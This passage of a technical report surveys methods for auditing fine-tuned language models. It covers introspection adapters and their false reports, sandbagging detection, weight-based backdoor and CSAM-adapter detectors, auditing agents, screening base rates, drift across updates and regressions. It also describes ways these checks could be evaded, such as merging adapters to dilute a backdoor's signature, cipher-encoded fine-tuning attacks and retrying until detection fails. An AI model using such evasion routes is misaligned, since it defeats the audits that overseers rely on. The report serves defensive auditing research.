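|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, familiar | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
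| Qwen3 14B, new | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, familiar | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, new | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

DAIA was the most accurate in every row, but on Gemma's new categories it was barely more accurate than always giving the same answer. On a measure that weights the three labels equally, the ordinary reader did better than DAIA in three of the four rows. Part of DAIA's advantage in accuracy may therefore come from choosing common labels more often.

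Some of the labels may be noise. An average change of 0.08 points was enough to label a fine-tune safer or riskier. The elections category had only 20 requests, so two answers moving by one point each could change the label for that category.

The readers did better at writing longer reports. In all six comparisons, their reports matched the measured changes more closely than what the fine-tunes wrote without a reader, and DAIA's matched best. A simple classifier can't write such reports. But a provider that mainly wants to know whether a fine-tune has become less safe could run the 1,523 requests instead. At 500 tokens each, that takes about 10¹⁷ operations for a 70-billion-parameter model, before scoring the answers. In the compute example, a reader needs about the same amount per fine-tune when N is 6,000. A reader would be more useful for problems outside the test set, but its accuracy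 was also lowest there.

### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues list a high rate of false reports among the main limitations of their method. When a fine-tune has none of the behaviours from the reader's training, the reader still tends to report one of them. This was especially common when they applied the reader to the base model. The headline *AuditBench* figure does not reflect the problem, because an agent that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones still succeeds.

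In their sandbagging test, they applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed, which ten other detection methods had failed to identify reliably. About 33.0% of the adapter's answers claimed some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of its answers on comparable models that were not sandbagging. It also usually got the details wrong, giving passwords and subjects that resembled its training examples. The higher rate could be a useful warning, but a single report of sandbagging is weak evidence. They also had no harmless fine-tunes of the same base model to use as a control.

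A provider could reduce the problem by running the reader on fine-tunes it knows to be harmless and recording how often each kind of report appears. It would then need to investigate a claim only if that claim appeared clearly more often than usual. Combining many answers, as in the encryption test, removes false reports that appear only once, but not those the reader repeats. Another option is to train the reader to answer yes-or-no questions about specific behaviours, which somebody has to propose first. Shenoy and colleagues reached over 90% accuracy at judging whether a proposed behaviour was correct.

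Memorisation may be part of the cause. Boëlle and colleagues found that an ordinary reader had almost perfectly memorised its training fine-tunes within 300 steps, and that its *AuditBench* results then got slightly worse. Their remedy is to create extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing fine-tunes:

θ_new = λθ_i + (1 − λ)θ_j

Here θ stands for a model's weights and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The averaged model usually has some of both behaviours, so its correct description combines the two. When averaged models made up 75% of those used in training, the share of correct descriptions on *AuditBench* rose by 4.7 percentage points. Averaging adds variety without more fine-tuning, but it can't add a kind of behaviour that none of the original fine-tunes has.

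*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also raises some doubt about whether models that describe themselves are examining their internal states. It re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models. The objection applies less directly to readers, because the question is the same for every fine-tune and can't give away the answer. A reader could still work by recognising patterns that go with certain kinds of training, without any self-examination. For a provider, whether the descriptions are correct matters more than whether the reader examines itself.

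*Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) shows that whoever controls a fine-tune's weights can make such a reader fail. A reader's findings are therefore more trustworthy when the provider trained the fine-tune and has held the weights since.

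## Screening large numbers of customer fine-tunes

A company that lets customers train their own models may have thousands of fine-tunes to check, nearly all of them harmless. Even an accurate method can raise more false alarms than the company has time to investigate. The company's options depend on how many fine-tunes there are and who holds the weights and training data.

### How many fine-tunes there are

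OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By the following April, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The company is closing the service in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI will keep running existing fine-tunes until it retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, eight days after the training deadline.

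Other services still offer fine-tuning, mostly on open-weight models. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, opened in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20. The models now range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). A screening method that works with only one base model would need a separate version for each. In July 2026 the company also released Inkling, its own 975-billion-parameter open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the model wrote and ran a job to fine-tune itself, so making a fine-tune may soon take very little human work.

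The best-known public collection is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late 2026. Hugging Face (2026) gave a total of just over 2 million for 2025, so the site has been adding roughly 3,000 a day. Many are compressed copies rather than new fine-tunes. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 170,000 derivatives on the site by December, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own count was over 300,000, which is presumably higher because the company counts differently or includes other sites.

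Hugging Face had hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters in early 2026, but they were for many different base models. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model with the most adapters, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) kept only 958 after removing those with missing licences, unusual formats or damaged weights. A single company may have a similar number, as *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) counted 874 adapters in one commercial image service.

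Anyone who screens public adapters also has to identify the base model of each one, because BA only makes sense as a change to a particular W. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched Hugging Face for adapters for two base models and randomly sampled 40 for each. Only 6 of the 80 passed its checks. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% were for a different base than the one searched for, and another 18% changed almost nothing. Most of the mismatched adapters may work well with the right base, but a screener who trusted the search results would analyse them against the wrong one.

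### Finding backdoors in the weights

An adapter is already a weight difference, so a provider can examine it without running either model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) describes a way to check adapter weights for backdoors, such as one that makes the model answer "HACKED" whenever the prompt contains "cf". A provider can use the method without knowing the trigger.

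It starts by splitting the change into simple patterns. Any adapter of rank r can be written as

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here v determines which inputs activate a pattern, u is the direction that the pattern adds to the output, and σ, called a singular value, is its strength. The patterns run from strongest to weakest. Linking one trigger to one response should take very few of them, so a backdoor should concentrate the strength in the first. The detector calculates five statistics, where pⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values:

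| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Strength of the strongest pattern |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σ σⱼ²) | Overall size of the change |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σ σⱼ | The strongest pattern's share of the total |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ | How evenly the patterns share the strength |
| Kurtosis | calculated from the entries of BA | Whether a few entries are unusually large |

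For example, a rank-4 adapter with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. If the singular values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the concentration rises to 0.70 and the entropy falls to 0.94.

The researchers calculated these statistics for four matrices in one layer's attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. The matrices produce the queries, keys, values and output. Five statistics for each give a signature of 20 numbers, which the researchers rescaled so that each had the same average and spread. The detector then uses logistic regression, which turns the rescaled signature z into a score between 0 and 1:

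s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + c))

Training on labelled adapters sets the 20 weights in w and the constant c. The detector flags an adapter if s is above a threshold.

This takes little compute. The first four statistics come from an r × r matrix that has the same singular values as BA. Kurtosis needs the full product, which brings the total to about 10¹⁰ operations per adapter for rank-16 adapters in a model with a width of 8,192. Screening 100,000 adapters would then take 10¹⁵ operations, less than Diff Mining uses on one fine-tune of a 70-billion-parameter model. Storage isn't a serious obstacle either. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives 2 gigabytes as an example of an adapter's size. At that size, 100,000 adapters would take up 200 terabytes, but the detector would have to read only about 2 megabytes of each.

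Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each detector learned from 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then correctly classified all 100 new ones, 50 of each kind.

Fifty harmless adapters are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 5.8% would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 50, and at that rate it would wrongly flag about 5,800 of 100,000 harmless fine-tunes. The test was also easier than screening real customer fine-tunes. The new adapters came from the same datasets and used the same two triggers as the training set. They also all had the same rank and changed the same layer, whereas the 958 public Llama adapters varied in rank and in which layers they changed.

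The signs of a backdoor also differed between models. The researchers measured each statistic by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored adapter above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The statistic with the highest AUROC, averaged over the four matrices, was concentration for Qwen (0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). A provider would therefore need labelled adapters for every new base model.

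An attacker who knows about the detector might be able to spread the backdoor over more patterns, and the researchers did not test this. The detector also looks only for backdoors, which narrowly link a trigger to a response. It may be unable to detect a fine-tune that openly answers dangerous questions, because that doesn't require such a link.

### Identifying an image adapter's subject

The detector's score reveals little about what an adapter does, but the direction u₁ can reveal more. When u₁ was converted into tokens for the Llama adapters trained on data with 5% backdoor examples, a form of "HACK" ranked about fifth on average. With 1% backdoor examples, it was usually missing from the top 20.

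Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, used u₁ for a problem where examining weights may be the only lawful option. People have made adapters that cause image models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and generating images to test such an adapter could itself be illegal. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, assumed that an adapter learns to add a direction w to the model's activations when it detects a cue a in the input:

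ΔW = γwaᵀ

For an input x, the adapter then adds γ(a·x)w. In this simple case, u₁ points along w regardless of the strength γ or the cue. So an uploader should not be able to hide the adapter's subject by rescaling the adapter or choosing a different trigger word. For the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team joined the u₁ vectors from 16 attention matrices into a list of 12,480 numbers and trained a simple classifier on it.

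They could not train illegal adapters, so they used age as a stand-in. They made 300 adapters from synthetic faces of adults, young people and children, and the classifier separated the three groups with an average AUROC of 0.993. They then applied the classifier to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, and it never gave any age group a probability above 70%. By the same calculation as before, zero false alarms in 627 tests would be unlikely if the true rate were above 0.5%, so this is better evidence than a test on 50.

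The method also worked fairly well on hidden subjects. Its average AUROC was 0.83 on 60 adapters in which the age of the faces depended on a trigger word, compared with 1.00 on similar adapters without the trigger. For children it was still 0.96.

Because the detector targets age rather than CSAM itself, it would presumably flag an adapter trained on ordinary family photographs. The researchers do not claim that it would recognise the illegal combination of children and sexual content. They also found two moderately effective evasion techniques and withheld the details. Like the backdoor detector, this one needs separate training for each base model.

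Their survey of 63,288 public image adapters shows why a provider might want to use the weights anyway. Only 21% came with detailed training records, which uploaders can falsify. But about a fifth of the adapters whose structure the team could determine changed no attention matrices, so both detectors might have nothing to examine in them.

### Agents that read the training data

A company that trains fine-tunes for its customers may also have the training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 access to the data, the base model and the fine-tune. The agent investigated each fine-tune and scored its risk from 0 to 10.

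They tested it on eight attacks customers could carry out through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Individual training examples in these attacks look harmless, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets. One attack teaches the model a cipher and puts harmful content only in the encrypted examples. The agent worked out the cipher by reading a few of them, then sent both models an encrypted harmful request. The base model didn't understand it, while the fine-tune complied. The agent was comparing outputs, but it could find the right prompt only because it had read the data.

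The team also included five harmless fine-tunes and ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged, at two thresholds for the risk score.

| What the agent could do | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Both | 5.6% | 20.3% |
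| Both, plus safety tests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the full dataset and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Both, with ten audits and a final auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Questioning the models was almost useless on its own, because the agent didn't know what to ask. The summaries helped it find an attack that hid 1% harmful data in an otherwise ordinary dataset. The hardest attack to detect trained the model on a misaligned model's number sequences, which contained no visible sign of a problem.

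The false-alarm rates are very uncertain. Each comes from 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, so one audit changes the rate by a percentage point, and those audits covered only five models. Some high scores were partly justified. A fine-tune for Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally answered harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. A provider has to decide whether to block a customer for accidental damage like this.

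An audit that only reads data and questions the models takes about 24 steps and several minutes. It costs about $1, less than 1% of the $120 the team paid for an average fine-tune, but it detected only about a fifth of attacks at the 1% threshold. Running ten audits and a final auditor would presumably cost at least $10 per fine-tune, or $1 million for 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models, so the detection rates are probably out of date. Egler and colleagues expected access to a model's internals, including model diffing, to improve detection.

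### Why most of the flags are false

Suppose a provider hosts 100,000 fine-tunes, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector finds 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

0.95 × 100 = 95 true flags

0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false flags

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged fine-tunes are harmful, or 8.7%. In general, if a share p of fine-tunes is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of flags that are correct is

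pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

When harmful fine-tunes are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. In this example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% adds five true flags, while halving the false-alarm rate removes about 500 false ones. Small providers also have far fewer false flags to investigate. The image service with 874 adapters would have only about nine, which one person could handle.

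A large provider needs a second stage that examines only the flagged fine-tunes and can therefore devote more resources to each. The table shows the results if this stage confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears different shares of the harmless ones. The last row instead uses the auditing agent's published detection rate of 56.2% and false positive rate of 1%, assuming they hold for fine-tunes that the first stage has already flagged.

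| Second stage | Harmful fine-tunes still flagged | Harmless ones still flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Clears 90% of false flags | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Clears 99% of false flags | 86 | 10 | 90% |
| Auditing agent | 53 | 10 | 84% |

At an hour per flag, a person would need 27 working weeks to investigate all 1,094. Clearing 99% of the false flags first would reduce this to about two and a half weeks. The auditing agent would clear nearly as many false flags, but the two stages together would miss almost half of the harmful fine-tunes.

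The second stage has to make different mistakes from the first. If both detectors flag harmless medical fine-tunes for the same reason, for example, the second might clear far fewer than 99% of the false flags. Combining different kinds of evidence should help. After a weight-only screen, a provider could use Diff Mining to look for unexpected subjects, or an introspection adapter to suggest behaviours for an agent to test. If the base model's logits are stored, running Diff Mining on all 1,094 flagged fine-tunes of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a tenth of what one Delta-Crosscoder needs at that size.

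Showing that such a system works would take a large test. A provider would need to see the second stage clear about 300 false flags without a mistake to be reasonably confident that it wrongly confirms no more than 1% of them. If the first stage flags 1% of harmless fine-tunes, getting 300 false flags means screening about 30,000 of them. The backdoor study used 50 harmless fine-tunes for each base model in its final test, and the auditing study used five in total.

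The number of harmful fine-tunes can also grow, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has about an even chance that at least one succeeds. A provider can make repeated attempts harder by closing accounts after a confirmed attack, but it can't safely close them based on a first-stage flag alone, because more than nine in ten of those flags are wrong.

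### Privacy and weights that no provider sees

Weight-only screening requires no access to a customer's data, while the auditing agent reads individual training examples and its summary tool passes the whole dataset to another model. A provider could limit this access by screening the weights of all 100,000 fine-tunes and reading the data only for the 1,094 it flags. But 999 of those customers would have done nothing wrong, and a score based on 20 statistics would do little to help the provider explain to them why it needs to read their data.

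Thinking Machines Lab promises Tinker's customers that they own their content and that the company will never train on it. That promise alone doesn't settle whether a provider may inspect the content for misuse. Tinker stores checkpoints and updates the weights, while customers control their data and write their own training code, including the rewards for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of the text during training, so an agent may have no complete dataset to read beforehand. Egler and colleagues tested only fine-tunes trained on fixed datasets.

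People can fine-tune open-weight models privately, so there may be no provider to screen the fine-tunes. A site such as Hugging Face can screen uploads, but at 3,000 new models a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false flags daily. If an uploader has merged an adapter into its base model, the site has to identify the base before subtracting it, and the subtraction is less exact if the merged model has been compressed.

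A fine-tune that nobody uploads can be screened only if its weights turn up later, perhaps in a police investigation. Africa and colleagues suggest their method for such cases because it needs no description of the adapter and generates no images.

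## How small updates add up

Screening a customer fine-tune takes one comparison with its base model. But when a developer keeps updating the same model, each update can pass its own check even as the total change, or drift, grows large.

### The arithmetic of repeated updates

Suppose a developer measures how far each update moves a model's activations and investigates any update that moves them more than 1 unit. Fifty updates of 0.9 units would all pass. If they all push in the same direction, the model ends up 45 units from where it started. If their directions are independent, it ends up about 6.4 units away (0.9 × √50), because the squares of the distances add up.

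In general, if v_j is the change from update j, then

‖v₁ + … + v_n‖² = Σ ‖v_j‖² + 2 Σ v_a · v_b

where the last sum covers every pair of updates. It is positive if the updates mostly reinforce each other and negative if they mostly cancel. For n updates of equal size s, with an average cosine similarity of c between pairs, the total distance is

s √(n + n(n − 1)c)

Fifty updates make 1,225 pairs, so an average similarity of 0.1 raises the total from 6.4 units to 15.5. Two updates with that similarity would still look almost unrelated, because they are nearly at right angles.

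Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem. To guarantee a total change below 1 unit after fifty updates, the developer would have to investigate any update that changed the model by more than 0.02, which may be smaller than the measurement noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, estimated this noise for behavioural tests by testing the same model twice. With 30 questions per trait, each worded in six ways, the smallest change the tests could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points at best, and 6 to 11 points in noisier cases. If each of ten updates lowered a score by 2 points, comparing each version with the previous one would not reliably detect the change, but comparing the last version with the first would clearly show the 20-point drop.

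Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured how far successive updates reinforce or cancel each other. The experiment taught a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. The model also has an n-gram memory, a large lookup table whose rows are selected by short sequences of tokens. Wu compared three ways of storing what the model learned:

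- **N-gram memory:** train only the table rows that the new language uses.
- **Single adapter:** keep training the same rank-16 LoRA adapter.
- **Merged adapters:** train a new rank-16 adapter for each language and merge it into the weights before the next.

After each language, Wu recorded the activations that produce the logits on the same 128 mathematics problems. The table gives the changes as percentages of the original activations' size. The second and fourth rows follow from Wu's totals of the squared changes.

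| | N-gram memory | Merged adapters | Single adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the first language | 25% | 45% | 46% |
| Typical change from each later language | 26% | 37% | 50% |
| Distance from the base after seven | 26% | 64% | 97% |
| Distance if all changes were independent | 69% | 101% | 130% |

The updates partly cancelled each other out in all three cases, especially in the n-gram memory. This is encouraging, but Wu ran the sequence once, with the languages in one order. If a developer trains every release towards the same goal, such as higher user ratings, the updates might reinforce each other instead.

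A large distance isn't necessarily harmful either. The model with merged adapters solved 94 of the mathematics problems, compared with 71 for the base. Much of that difference arose because the scoring software could read the merged model's final answers more often.

### Which earlier version to compare with

Whether a developer notices drift depends on which earlier version they compare with.

| Compared with | What it shows | What it can miss |
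|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Sudden changes, and which update caused them | Slow drift |
| Fixed anchor | The total change | Changes that leave the distance about the same, and the loss of anything learned after the anchor |
| Both | Sudden changes and slow drift | The slow loss of something learned after the anchor |

The n-gram memory illustrates why an anchor isn't enough. Its distance from the base stayed between 21% and 26% after every language, although each language moved the activations by about 26%. With merged adapters, the distance fell from 76% after five languages to 64% after seven.

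The distance from an anchor also becomes less sensitive to new updates as it grows. If a model is already 45 units away and the next update moves it 5 units at right angles to the earlier change, the new distance is √(45² + 5²), or about 45.3. The update is five times the alarm level but changes the distance by less than 1%. A comparison with the previous version would show the full 5 units and trigger the alarm.

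A developer who uses both comparisons can still miss the loss of a behaviour. Suppose the third release learns to refuse requests for a new kind of fraud, and the next ten releases gradually lose this behaviour. The change between consecutive releases may be too small to notice, and the final release behaves like the anchor, which never refused such requests. To detect the loss, the developer has to compare the final release with the third.

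Wu found evidence that a model forgets more of a language when its activations have moved further since it learned that language. For each language, Wu compared the final activations with those from the checkpoint where the model had just learned it. On average they had moved 39% with the n-gram memory, 38% with the single adapter and 30% with merged adapters. The model's prediction loss on earlier languages rose about equally with the n-gram memory and the single adapter, and about half as much with merged adapters. The distance from the base on mathematics problems alone would have wrongly suggested that the n-gram memory forgets least. The rank correlation between forgetting and drift since learning was 0.85 across 18 combinations of language and method, and 0.71 in a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B.

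A developer can no longer usefully compare activations directly against an anchor after switching to a separately pretrained model. The anchor may become impractical well before that, because reviewers will struggle to find new changes if every diff against it lists thousands of known ones. A dictionary trained on the anchor may also no longer fit the updated model's activations.

The developer can then choose a newer anchor, but this resets the measured drift to zero. Replacing the anchor automatically every ten releases would bring back the original problem, since each group of ten could drift by just under the limit. It is safer to review the total change from the old anchor before replacing it. Behavioural tests don't depend on the model's internal representations, so they can still use the old anchor's results.

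### How drift builds up inside the network

An update can change a layer's output in two ways: the layer's own weights may be different, and earlier layers may send it different activations. Let h_ℓ be the old input to layer ℓ and E_ℓ the change in that input. If F_ℓ is the old layer and F′_ℓ the new one, the change passed to the next layer is

E_ℓ₊₁ = [F′_ℓ(h_ℓ) − F_ℓ(h_ℓ)] + [F′_ℓ(h_ℓ + E_ℓ) − F′_ℓ(h_ℓ)]

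The first bracket is the change that this layer adds, and the second is the change it carries forward from earlier layers. Small changes can therefore grow quickly. If each of 48 layers adds 1 unit in the same direction and enlarges the change it receives by 5%, the total reaches 188 units rather than 48. Layers can also shrink or cancel earlier changes.

The n-gram memory feeds into the network only at layer 2, and every layer's own weights stayed fixed, so any change at later layers was carried forward from there. On the mathematics problems, the activations had changed by 4% at layer 12, 9% at layer 24 and 35% at layer 36, which means the layer where drift is largest isn't necessarily the one that caused it. A diff at the middle layer, a common choice for crosscoders and the Activation Difference Lens, would have shown a much smaller change than one nearer the end. With the single adapter,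 the change rose to 139% at layer 36 and fell to 100% at layer 48.

Drift can also build up for some time without changing what the model writes. Suppose the most likely token leads the next by 2.8 logits and each update reduces the lead by 0.5. A model that always picks the most likely token will give the same output after five updates and a different one after the sixth. Comparing logits could show the trend from the start, before comparing outputs would reveal any change.

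Safety behaviour can change abruptly too. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites studies in which models stayed stable for several training steps and then quickly failed. Kaplan found a threshold when fine-tuning Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers about gaining resources or influence barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, a version trained on 75% harmful advice was already 30 points less aligned than one trained only on correct advice. These were separate fine-tunes of a small model, not successive updates, but a developer who tests only the default setting could miss similar drift.

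There has been less work on safety over a series of updates. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on one domain after another compounds the damage to safety, and that existing defences deal with only one fine-tune at a time.

### Why merged adapters lose their compact form

After a developer merges t adapters of rank r, the total change to a weight matrix is

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_tA_t

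which can have a rank of up to tr. In Wu's experiment, seven merged adapters of rank 16 could reach rank 112, while the single adapter stayed at rank 16 or below.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 128 adapters of rank 16 contain as many numbers as the matrix itself, and merging 256 could bring the total change to full rank. An operator who merged one every hour could reach full rank in under 11 days. With rank-1 adapters, which Baseten considered merging continuously, it would take 171 days at the same hourly rate.

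Merging adapters could hide a backdoor from the weight-only detector. The rank-4 adapter in the earlier example, with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1, had a concentration of 0.70. If the operator merges it with six harmless rank-4 adapters whose singular values are all 1, and none of the patterns overlap, the concentration falls to 7/34, or 0.21. That is lower than the 0.25 of a single rank-4 adapter with no dominant pattern. The operator should therefore screen each adapter before merging it, and keep a copy.

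But a compact change isn't always a small one. The single adapter had the lowest rank and still moved the activations on mathematics problems further than merged adapters did. For an input h, the size of the effect is

‖ΔW h‖² = Σ σ_j² (v_j · h)²

where σ_j is the strength of pattern j and v_j determines which inputs activate it. One strong pattern that ordinary text activates can have more effect than a hundred that it rarely activates. The single adapter also had to reuse the same few directions for every language. Its accuracy on the first six languages fell by an average of 11.7 percentage points after the model had learned them, compared with 7.0 points for merged adapters.

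### Following features from task to task

The distance between two sets of activations doesn't show which concepts changed. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains forgetting through changes to the direction that represents each feature. The direction can fade (get shorter) or turn towards those of other features, which makes the features harder to tell apart. Later layers may also keep reading the old direction after the feature has moved, which the paper calls readout misalignment.

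They measure how distinctly a model represents feature i by its allocated capacity:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

Here φ_i is the feature's direction, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. If two features have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, each has a capacity of 0.8. If one then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5.

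They first tested these ideas on an artificial model with 80 known features and 20 dimensions. It forgot more when successive tasks activated the same features but used them differently, and adding layers made this worse. They then trained a small six-layer image model on five tasks, such as telling dogs from trucks. After the last task, they trained crosscoders on the checkpoints from all five tasks and followed each task's five most important latents.

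As accuracy on earlier tasks fell, the latents faded but did not overlap much more. To test whether the classifiers had become misaligned with the latents, Masip and colleagues rebuilt each task's classifier using the latents' new directions. This restored accuracy for the first task but helped only slightly with the others, so fading was probably the main cause of the drop. When all the tasks shared one classifier, overlap seemed to matter more. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they did not test whether their conclusions hold with a different crosscoder.

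Gradual fading would be easy to miss in a series of crosscoder comparisons. If each update shortens a latent's direction by 15%, comparing each model with the previous one gives 0.425 on the Δ score that Minder and colleagues used, which is within the range for shared latents. Comparing the tenth update with the anchor gives 0.098, which would class the latent as exclusive to the anchor.

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, used a frozen SAE both to measure drift and to limit it during training. For latent i, they define drift as

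d_i = mean |f_i(current model) − f_i(reference model)|

and add a penalty to the training loss:

L_protect = mean over latents of p_i max(0, d_i − ε)²

The allowance ε lets each latent move a little without a penalty, and p_i is higher for latents that the new task doesn't use. A second penalty encourages the latents the task does use to move enough for the model to learn.

Setting a limit for each latent matters because a few latents can change a lot while the average change stays small. If the only limit were an average change of 0.01 across 16,384 latents, sixteen latents could each move 10 units as long as the rest stayed still.

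The basic method uses the original model as the reference and keeps no data from earlier tasks. A replay version records the model's activations on 200 examples of each task just after the model learns it, then penalises later changes to those activations. Ning and colleagues tested both on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks, and MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. The table shows how much of its original score on each task the model kept, on average, at the end of each sequence.

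| Training method | Gemma 2 9B, TRACE | Gemma 2 9B, MedCL | Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 69.3% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Basic method | 93.2% | 80.5% | 93.0% |
| Replay version | 97.0% | 92.6% | 97.9% |

The basic method increased the time per training step by 11%, and the replay version by 33%. The replay version's advantage fits Wu's finding that the checkpoint where a model learned a task is the better reference, although its stored examples may also have helped. The SAE also has to fit the model well. For Llama, the public SAEs reconstructed only about 57% of the variance, so the team trained one that reached about 90%.

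These are benchmark sequences on fairly small models, not real product updates. Using the same SAE to restrain training and to check the result is also risky. The penalty discourages only changes that the SAE can represent, so training might put more of the change where the SAE can't detect it. A developer should check the finished model with a different dictionary or behavioural tests.

### Regressions that averages hide

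A new model version can score higher overall and still fail on questions the old one answered correctly. Researchers call these failures negative flips and first measured them in image classification. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied them in a situation similar to customer fine-tuning. They replaced a base model and retrained the same task adapter on the new one.

Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2. But 10.27% of all the questions were negative flips, meaning that Llama 1 answered them correctly and Llama 2 did not. The net gain was only 0.17 percentage points because Llama 2 correctly answered another 10.44% that Llama 1 had got wrong.

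The team's remedy was to train the new adapter further, to match the old fine-tune where the adapter predicted the wrong token and the new fine-tune elsewhere. This reduced negative flips on HellaSwag by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. It was much less effective when the new model was far better than the old one. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on HellaSwag increased slightly.

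Negative flips are still common in newer models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined six updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. But in the five updates that stayed within one model generation or moved to the next comparable one, the new model failed on 10 to 17 of the HumanEval programming problems that the old one had solved. The old models had each solved 43 to 125 problems.

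Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would get worse, using the new model's confidence and several measures of how much the two models differed. No measure worked best across all tasks and updates. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the change in the last layer's activations predicted worse answers barely better than guessing, so a large internal change on a question does not reliably indicate that the answer got worse.

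They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three examples they discuss. In the other two, it lost about as many correct answers as it restored, or more.

Negative flips can also accumulate. If each of six updates breaks 10% of the anchor's remaining correct answers and none restores any, 47% will be lost by the end. Average accuracy could still rise throughout if the model gains enough new correct answers. In practice, later updates will restore some of the lost answers, so the developer has to rerun the anchor's questions to find out how many are still lost. Adding new abilities may be a particular risk. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that, in classification, negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories. *Multimodal Abstention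 That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits negative flips directly when giving a model the option to decline to answer.

Averaging over behaviours causes a similar problem. In a preliminary test, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven traits, but the overall score did not move. If one trait falls by 14 points and the other six stay the same, the average falls by only 2, too little for Kaplan's tests to detect reliably.

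Some apparent regressions are random variation. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Before counting the new version's negative flips, a developer can estimate this background rate by running the old version twice.

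## Monitoring models that learn from their users

Drift is harder to track when a model learns from its users, because updates can arrive every few hours and nobody chooses the training data in advance. Only a few products work this way so far.

### How much deployed models learn from users

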